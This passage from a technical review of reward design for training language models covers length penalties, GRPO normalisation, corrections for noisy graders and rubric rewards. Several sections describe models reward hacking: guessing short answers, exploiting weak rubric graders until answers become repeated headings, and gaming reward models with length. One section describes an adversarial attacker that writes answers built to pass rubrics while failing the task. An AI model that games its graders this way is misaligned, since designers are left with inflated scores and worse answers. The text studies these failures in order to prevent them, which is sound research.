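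*LACONIC* derives a cap on $\lambda$ that rules this out. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a maximum length of $L_{\max}$, the longest correct answer earns $1 - \lambda(L_{\max} - B)/B$, which is positive as long as $\lambda$ is below $B/(L_{\max} - B)$. For a limit $B$ of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1.

As derived, the formula rewards the model for every token an answer falls below the limit. In a test with *LACONIC*'s settings, this drove the model to extremely short, degenerate answers early in training. *LACONIC* therefore penalises only answers above the limit, but still adjusts the weight using the plain average length. This change weakens the theoretical guarantee: with a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, accuracy could be up to 50 percentage points below the best possible.

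### LEASH

*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) uses the same design with a different safeguard. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. An answer above the limit loses the weight $\lambda$ times its relative overshoot (the excess tokens divided by the limit), and the result is clipped to between −1 and 1. With a limit of 4,000 tokens and a weight of 0.1, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. At a weight of 1 it scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. Because of the clipping, a wrong answer scores −1 at any length, so it can tie with a correct one but never score higher.

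They trained two open models on 3,939 mathematics problems that the larger one solved on some of four attempts but not all. For each limit, they compared a moving weight with a weight fixed at the same starting value, 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. The table shows averages over four sets of competition problems:

| Model and limit | Weight | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
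| 1.5 billion parameters, original | none | 33.1 | 15,727 |
| Limit 4,000 | fixed | 31.5 | 6,635 |
| Limit 4,000 | moving | 33.9 | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters, original | none | 75.5 | 19,553 |
| Limit 12,000 | fixed | 73.5 | 15,953 |
| Limit 12,000 | moving | 74.6 | 14,428 |
| Limit 8,000 | fixed | 69.9 | 12,072 |
| Limit 8,000 | moving | 70.1 | 12,042 |

The moving weight gave shorter and more accurate answers in two of the three comparisons, and the third was practically a tie. The paper tests only one fixed weight per limit, so a better fixed weight might have done as well. It also doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs. The 60% reduction in the abstract applies only to the smaller model. On general-knowledge and science questions, the larger model with the 12,000 limit scored slightly higher with the fixed weight (71.2%) than with the moving weight (70.4%).

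The weight rose and fell as intended. In the run with the 4,000-token limit, answers to the training problems started at around 9,000 tokens, so the weight initially rose by about 0.006 per step. It peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, when answers averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Answers became this short because the weight stops rising only when their average length reaches the limit, so the penalty is strongest at that point. Answers over the limit then keep losing points until the weight falls back to zero. A weight of zero removes the pressure to shorten answers, but nothing in the reward makes them longer again unless length helps accuracy.

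The limit also applies only to the mix of problems used in training. The same model averaged 5,873 tokens on the competition problems, well above 4,000. A designer who needs a particular average in use would have to train on a mix of problems like the one the model will face, or set a lower limit.

### Where the size of the weight makes no difference

These systems train with GRPO or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

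Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, show that this division can cancel the penalty weight. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and answer $i$ has a length cost of $c_i$. With $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ as the average and standard deviation of the costs, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \lambda c_i) - (1 - \lambda \bar c)}{\lambda\sigma_c} = -\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

A weight of 0.01 therefore has practically the same effect as a weight of 1. In such groups, the tuning rule can only switch the penalty on or off.

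The same happens when every answer is wrong, unless the system clips the reward as LEASH does. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers to problems it cannot yet solve. Groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong can be common. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a model attempted each of 3,000 problems eight times. It solved 56.8% of them every time and never solved 17.4%. The size of the weight would matter only for the remaining problems, about a quarter of the total.

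Wei and colleagues avoid the cancellation by normalising correctness and length separately before applying the weights. Their tuning rule gives a reward more weight the more it varies relative to its average and the further it is from its maximum. It also keeps the weight on correctness at or above a set minimum.

### An average can hide the hard problems

Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of nine easy problems and 16,000 on a hard one, for an average of 2,500. To meet a limit of 2,000, it has to cut 5,000 tokens in total. The formula as derived penalises every token equally, so training should cut tokens where they contribute least to accuracy, which is an argument for limiting the average instead of each answer. But *LACONIC* and LEASH penalise only answers above the limit. The easy answers are already below it, so the penalty gives no incentive to shorten them, and all 5,000 tokens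 have to come from the hard problem.

*LACONIC*'s results are consistent with this. It trained one model under four limits and tested it on the difficult AIME 2024 problems and the easier MATH set:

| Limit | AIME accuracy (%) | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 85.9 |
| 2,000 | 34.8 | 85.6 |
| 1,750 | 31.2 | 84.8 |
| 1,500 | 29.6 | 84.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.1 | 83.8 |

Tightening the limit from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME, which is two of its 30 problems, and by 1.9 points on MATH. The comparison with the original model is less informative because training also cut off every answer at about 4,000 tokens. A run with that cutoff and no length penalty scored 29.6% on AIME, lower than the run with the 2,000-token limit. *LACONIC* acknowledges that a global average may not suit particular prompts.

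Several methods therefore set a limit or weight for each problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the share of attempts that succeed, so the penalty is weaker on problems the model rarely solves. Wei and colleagues set a target length for each problem, equal to the average length of the model's correct answers, and an answer loses reward if it is much shorter or longer than the target. If the correct answers have 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, the target is 1,000. If no answer is correct, the target becomes the maximum length, which encourages longer attempts.

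*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) supports this choice of target. It finds that length affects accuracy mainly on problems the model solves some of the time, and that accuracy on these problems peaks near the average length of correct answers. It also finds that rewarding length directly can backfire, producing longer answers or repetitive loops.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, estimate a problem's difficulty by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the answer. They divide a constant total penalty weight between reflection and overall length, using two hand-set thresholds on this count. A model could reduce the reflection penalty by rechecking its work without using the counted words.

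The evidence for per-problem limits is mixed. In *The Halt Vector*'s pool, correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, and a single limit gave no usable training signal on roughly half of the problems. In training, however, a global penalty shortened answers to AMC competition problems by 5.9%, more than any per-problem limit did. The best per-problem limit shortened them by 4.5% and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the global penalty and 81.3% for the original model. A second per-problem run reached 79.2%.

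*When Rewards Disagree* provides a more controlled comparison. It tunes one global weight with the rule described above and compares it with GRAB, a method that calculates new weights for each group of answers. Both runs started from the same model, used the same data and ended at nearly the same length:

| | Global weight | GRAB |
|---|---|---|
| Finding events, short videos (%) | 40.2 | 43.4 |
| Finding events, longer videos (%) | 42.2 | 44.2 |
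| General video questions (%) | 65.7 | 67.7 |
| Tokens, short videos | 556 | 579 |

GRAB was more accurate on all nine measures in the full comparison. The moving global weight's result on short videos is also close to the results for fixed weights. A straight line between the results for fixed weights of 1 and 4 would give 38.8% accuracy at 556 tokens, and the global weight reached 40.2%. It seems to have settled at a point on roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and length without a search.

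GRAB treats each reward as a list of scores across the group, rescales the lists to equal spread and finds the weighted mix that varies least. Rewards that agree with each other share their weight, and a reward that conflicts with the others gets more. In groups where all three rewards varied, the average weights were 0.15 for format, 0.39 for correctness and 0.46 for length. Length got the most weight because it conflicted with the other rewards, regardless of how much the designer cared about it. If only two rewards vary, each always gets a weight of one half.

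### When brevity pays by itself

Li, Lou and colleagues argue that adding a length term is the underlying mistake, because the model can earn it without solving the task. They multiply the task reward by a length factor instead:

$$\hat r = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $\bar\ell$ the group's average. They set $\alpha$ to 0.33, so a correct answer of average length earns 0.75. A wrong answer earns zero at any length.

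Suppose a model can reason at 1.5 times the average length and solve a problem 30% of the time, or guess at a tenth of the average length and be right 10% of the time. The length factor is 0.67 for reasoning and 0.97 for guessing. If the designer adds this factor to the task reward with a weight of 1, guessing scores 1.07 and reasoning 0.97, so the model learns to guess. If the designer multiplies the two instead, reasoning scores 0.20 and guessing 0.10. Multiplying reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. If reasoning succeeded only 12% of the time, guessing would score higher again.

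Every additive penalty they tried quickly shortened responses and severely reduced accuracy. With the multiplicative penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.1% of AIME 2024 problems using 7,923 tokens on average, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after training on correctness alone.

These tests used fixed weights, so they don't show that a changing weight fails in the same way. LEASH blocks much of the shortcut, since it gives no reward for being below the limit and gives every wrong answer −1. *LACONIC* is more vulnerable to it, because a wrong answer above the limit can still gain reward by getting shorter until it meets the limit.

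### Moving weight towards what the model has yet to learn

Some rules balance several rewards by how much the model still has to learn, without any limit. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models to be accurate, concise and clear. One of their two rules keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the entire reward by up to 2 when a new version of the model improves on the best trade-offs found so far. In GRPO as usually defined, a multiplier common to all answers cancels, just as the penalty weight does in an all-correct group. The other rule changes the weights themselves:

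$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

$J_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ together set how fast the weights change. The influence $I_i$ is large if learning reward $i$ also helps with the others, or if the model still has a lot to learn about it. If three weights each start at one third and the exponents are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, the new weights are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33.

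The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference was added to the weight on accuracy, which took longer to learn. Under GRPO, answers averaged 650 tokens with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 861 tokens and 83.0% for fixed equal weights. These figures are averages over the best trade-offs found during training. Two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, consistently lost accuracy as their answers became shorter, and the method helped them little.

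*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by dividing each reward's standard deviation in a batch by its mean, and makes the weights proportional to the results. When models were trained to call software tools, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the rule then moved weight to the reward for correct format. Accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark was 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The rule added less than 3% to training time, while Lu and colleagues' gradient calculation added about 160% to 190%.

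How much a model still has to learn about a reward doesn't show how much the designer values it. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and obeys a safety rule 99% of the time. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1 for correctness and about 0.1 for safety, so the safety rule gets a weight of only 0.09. The weight will recover only after the model starts to break the rule more often. A reward from a grader that marks at random would keep a high weight indefinitely, because its scores never settle. He and colleagues let designers multiply in their own priorities, which brings back some hand-tuning. Wei and colleagues' minimum weight on correctness is a simpler protection.

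### Limits on drift and on reward models

A moving weight can also limit the damage from a faulty reward. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on the scores of a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. Such predictions become less reliable as the text moves away from the examples that people judged. They therefore subtracted a penalty for drift from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. A feedback rule adjusted the penalty weight $\beta$ to keep the drift near a target:

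$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

If the target is 10 and the drift is 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and the weight rises by 2%. At that rate it doubles in 35 updates. This weight can never reach zero, like the event weights in Capture the Flag but unlike the length weight.

A limit on drift restricts how far the model moves, but not in which direction. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, while the drift penalty still kept the text fluent. People had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it.

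Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) limited the scores from the reward models. They trained a dialogue model against several reward models at once and found that a higher score from each corresponded to better dialogue only up to a point. They set the limits at those points and used Lagrange multipliers to adjust the weights, so that training did not reward the model for pushing a score far beyond the range in which it was informative. The points depended on how the reward models correlated with one another, and finding them required a separate evaluation of the dialogue. The method can therefore protect only against faults that this evaluation reveals.

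More recent work treats drift in different ways. *LACONIC* cites a 2025 method that uses a Lagrangian weight to control how far each update moves the policy. Li, Ma and colleagues left out the drift penalty in LEASH, where the reward comes from comparing answers with known solutions.

Li, Lou and colleagues tested their length factor with a learned reward model, where the problem Ziegler and colleagues faced still exists. Ordinary training on the reward model's scores raised a 4-billion-parameter model's result on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 66.6 to 85.8. But its score on a second benchmark, Alpaca-Eval, fell from 40.1 to 33.9, and its answers there grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. With the length factor, the model scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard and 44.1 on Alpaca-Eval, where its answers averaged 859 tokens. A designer who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed the reward hacking. The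 length factor helped because the designers already knew that reward models tend to favour long answers.

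## Language models scored by imperfect graders: correcting for error rates and changing the criteria

Designers often know less about the automatic grader that produces the reward than Li, Lou and colleagues knew about their reward model. For mathematics and code, the grader is usually a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on it, then gives 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For other tasks, designers use a second language model as the grader.

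Programs and judging models both make mistakes when they grade answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) cites programs that reject a correct fraction because the model wrote it in an equivalent form, and judging models that accept wrong answers containing stock phrases of careful reasoning. If such mistakes occur at random, a simple formula can recover the correct average reward. If they depend on features of the answer that the model can learn to produce, training makes the mistakes more common, and the designer has to change what the grader checks.

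### Correcting for random errors

Let $\rho_+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $\rho_-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho_-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$. The gap between them should be 1 but is only $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$. Subtracting $\rho_+$ from the observed reward $\tilde r$ brings the average for wrong answers back to 0, and dividing by the gap brings the average for correct answers back to 1:

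$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, an accepted answer receives a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The grader accepts 80% of correct answers, so the average reward for a correct answer is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so the average reward for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The divisor, 0.7, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.8 − 0.1), the same difference that determined the delivery robot's collision penalty.

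The correction fixes the average reward but makes individual rewards vary more. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the two possible rewards are 6 and −4, so the model needs many more samples before the average becomes clear. If the two rates add up to 1, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and no formula can correct its scores.

Wang, Liu and Li, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018), adapted this correction to reinforcement learning from work on mislabelled training data and also covered rewards with more than two levels. A table called a confusion matrix gives the probability $C(i,j)$ that a true reward $R_i$ appears as $R_j$, and the designer solves $\sum_j C(i,j)\hat R_j = R_i$ for the corrected rewards $\hat R_j$. If rewards are continuous, the designer must first round them to fixed levels. Using finer levels loses less precision but requires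 estimating a larger matrix.

When a grader gives only two possible scores, random errors at constant rates shrink the gap between right and wrong answers but don't reverse it, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that with more than two scores, errors can change which policy scores best. For example, if a grader reads half of all 10-point answers as 0 and 30% of all 5-point answers as 10, the better answers average 5 points and the worse ones 6.5.

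### What the correction gained

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the formula to small language models. They measured the error rates before training, on a fifth of the training problems. They spoiled half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, then counted how often the grader misjudged each kind. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and APPS, a set of programming problems:

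| Trained model | Grader | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
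| Qwen3-0.6B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

These runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The corrected run did better in all 16 further comparisons with artificial errors, across five models.

One result is odd. With artificial error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on error-free rewards reached only 65.7%. A correction cannot supply information that perfect grades lack. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it also acts as a form of regularisation. The algebra offers a more specific explanation, because subtracting the group's average removes $\rho_+$ and leaves only the division:

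$$\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r) = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

The correction used one pair of error rates for all problems, so it multiplied every advantage by the same number, 1.43. That weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model by 30% relative to the rewards. A designer could get the same effect by lowering that penalty's weight and adjusting the step size, without measuring any error rates. Some of the gains may therefore come from a better balance between the reward and the drift penalty.

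### Group normalisation cancels the correction

Standard GRPO cancels even the multiplier. If the grader accepts four of eight answers, the uncorrected rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 have an average of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives the same advantages. Any correction of the form $a\tilde r + b$, with $a$ above zero, cancels, just as the length penalty's weight does in a group of correct answers.

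El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. To estimate it, they subtract the part contributed by grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. With this change, Qwen3-0.6B improved from 76.5% to 79.1% under one grader and from 72.4% to 75.2% under the other.

They also ran the formula with ordinary normalisation, which should have reproduced the uncorrected results exactly, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower under the first grader and 0.8 points higher under the second. They took the drop as confirmation that the formula needs the adjusted divisor. But if two mathematically equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, chance or details of the code could also explain gains of less than 3 points. The evidence for Dr. GRPO is stronger because all the comparisons differ in the same direction.

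### Rates that shift and errors that cluster

An error rate measured before training may not stay accurate, because a model in training makes other mistakes besides simple ones like changed numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) estimate the false-negative rate during training. A rule-based program grades every answer, and a small language model rechecks the rejected ones.

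Suppose the program accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the recheck finds that 60 of the 600 rejected answers are correct. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, the false-negative rate is 60/460, or 13%. Cai and colleagues report that this method did better than competing ones. The recheck covers only rejected answers, so it cannot reveal wrong answers that the program accepts.

Researchers disagree about how much random errors matter in the long run. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the direction of learning under GRPO from the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. If the difference is positive, training favours correct answers; if it is zero, training drifts; and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers. On this theory, errors that leave the difference positive slow learning but don't change where it ends. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested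 this by adding errors to the grades of two small models on GSM8K. The accuracy gap between training with and without the added errors persisted even with many more sampled answers per problem. A possible reason, from El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, is that errors shrink the reward for being right while the drift penalty keeps its full strength, so training settles closer to the starting model.

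The formula also assumes that errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It describes an audit in which Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their value, so every rejection was a false negative. The rejections clustered in a few forms, such as stray spaces, final punctuation and particular formatting commands. A model's answers to one problem often share a form, so a false-negative rate of 20% might mean that the program rejects every correct answer to a fifth of the problems. All rewards for those problems are then 0, and the model learns nothing from them, even after rescaling.

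In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), noise correction reached 72.4% accuracy when the errors were symmetric and only slightly less, 71.3%, when the errors of two graders were correlated.

### Discounting rewards that look uncertain

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a paper from April 2026, does without error rates. The agent reduces an action's score when its own estimates or its human ratings disagree:

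$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five separate estimates of the action's value, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of ratings from three simulated annotators. The designer sets $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An action with an estimated value of 8 and a weighted uncertainty of 3 scores 2. An action with an estimated value of 5 and a weighted uncertainty of 0.25 scores 4, so the agent prefers the second action.

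The formula has the opposite effect on negative values. An action worth −8 with an uncertainty of 3 scores −2, while an action worth −5 with an uncertainty of 0.25 scores only −4. When every option is bad, the agent may therefore choose a worse one because its value is less certain.

Singha tested the method on grid worlds and simulated robots, not on language models. In one grid, three trap squares gave rewards that did not serve the real aim of reaching a goal worth 10 points. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent entered the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times. The discounting agent's mean reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent. Singha considers the lower reward intentional, since the traps supplied much of the standard agent's reward. But 1.23 is also far below the 10 points for reaching the goal, which suggests that the discounting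 agent seldom reached it.

The method relies on uncertainty being high where the reward is wrong. If all the annotators overlook the same fault, they agree, and the formula applies no discount.

### Rubrics, and errors the model can exploit

GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts, false positives included, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes. This is especially dangerous when the grader is a language model judging open-ended answers, because there are many ways to look right. Designers often give such a grader a rubric, a list of separate criteria for each question. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational assessment and survey its use with language models. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

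$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The grader sets $s_k$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and to 0 otherwise. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for listing the warning signs that call for emergency care, 3 for a correct dose and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. Both the criteria and their weights can be tuned.

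In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how models exploit this kind of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies provided a reference score by applying the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

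Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, and random errors at a constant rate would not keep raising the total reward. This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the rising share, because random errors make up a larger part of any new credit once a model stops improving. A correction based on error rates measured before training would have missed this continued climb. The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, where the model trained with the weak grader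 peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model continued to improve.

The graders made similar mistakes throughout. Of 53,447 false credits, 36% were for answers that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer left unstated or unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a merely relevant topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

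Designers can reduce such errors by leaving less to the grader's judgement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models that answer questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a position, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The language model is not given the target, so it cannot copy the target by mistake. The method also sets the reward to zero if the response fails an essential criterion, so extra detail cannot make up for a serious error. Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary verifiable rewards, and audits found fewer exploitable false positives.

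### A good grader can still apply a bad rubric

The strong grader did not solve the whole problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

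The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or unwanted material was absent. Such criteria are harder to write because nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, answers met more of the first kind of criteria (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). They also grew longer and contained more false claims.

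An outside measure can have the same gap. In the run with the strong grader, the HealthBench score rose until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without a rubric. HealthBench also gives 76% of its weight to things answers should contain. The rubric-free judgements come from language models too, so they are evidence of a decline but not proof. Still, they show that a designer should compare whole answers as well as rubric scores.

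### Scoring each step on a random subset of criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but varies which criteria count. At each training step, the method draws a new random subset of a question's criteria, dropping 30% or 50% of them but keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from that subset. All 16 answers to the question are scored on the same subset because GRPO compares their scores with one another. Unlike the tuning rules in earlier sections, this method uses no information about the agent's performance.

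Suppose two answers are each 4 points better than the group average, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If dropout removes each criterion with a 50% chance, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second answer's lead has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, which may slow the learning of shortcuts, but it doesn't remove the average incentive to use them. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

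They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions from two benchmarks outside the training set. The table shows these outside scores in per cent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and benchmark | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
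| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Late in the run without dropout, its answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

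In every row, the peak score without dropout is higher than any of the late scores with dropout. A designer who could occasionally score answers with an outside judge would gain more by keeping the best version of the model than by adding dropout and training to the end. The judge in these experiments cost about 20 times as much as the grader, which makes it too expensive for scoring every training answer but not for occasional checks.

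Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no judge. They give the model the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak grader's scores gave no reason to stop.

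Removing similar criteria together made dropout more effective. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight, so a shortcut usually still earns points, whereas dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. Block removal improved the outside scores at every model size on both benchmarks.

POW3R, which gives more weight to the most informative criteria, those on which a group's answers differ, had the opposite result. It averaged 27.0% late in training on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2% for a fixed rubric. The criteria on which the model's answers differ may be the ones it is learning to exploit. If so, the same risk applies to rules such as SAW, which move weight towards rewards that still vary.

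### Adding criteria as faults appear

Dropout cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. In DR Tulu (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues trained a model to write research reports with a rubric that grows during training. A language model compares several reports by the current policy on the same question, then adds criteria that reward newly found strengths or penalise newly found faults. If the policy starts padding some reports with irrelevant material, a new criterion can deduct points for it. To keep the list short, the method retains the criteria that best separate the reports.

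As with the mobile robots' moving thresholds, the designer can no longer use the training reward to track progress. Comparing the policy's own reports also works only while they differ. If they all have the same fault, as when every answer ran to the length limit, none of them provides a better example to learn from. A related method by Rezaei and colleagues (2025) compares the policy's answers with separate reference answers, which can reveal a fault that all the policy's answers share.

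Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October 2026, object that changing rubrics of this kind adapt only to behaviour that the policy has already produced. They make the point about Rezaei and colleagues' method and another one, but it applies equally to DR Tulu. Their own system, RubricArmor, looks for faults in the rubric before training begins:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task in some important way.
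2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a judge that cannot see the rubric confirms the failure.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric covered only the name, and the repaired one also covers the location.

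On nine sets of answer pairs with known winners, RubricArmor's rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer, the figure fell to 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three models on the rubrics and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

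Those comparisons were with other rubrics fixed before training, so they don't test whether RubricArmor does better than a rubric that changes during training. The training was also short, since three passes over 2,000 questions in batches of 128 come to about 47 updates. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the largest model's outside scores peaked only after 200 updates or more. Updates in the two studies are not strictly comparable, but RubricArmor's runs may have ended before serious reward hacking would have begun. The attacker, judge and repair model also share one underlying language model, so they may overlook the same faults. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a complement to rubrics that change during training, and a designer could repair the rubric first and then keep revising it as training proceeds.

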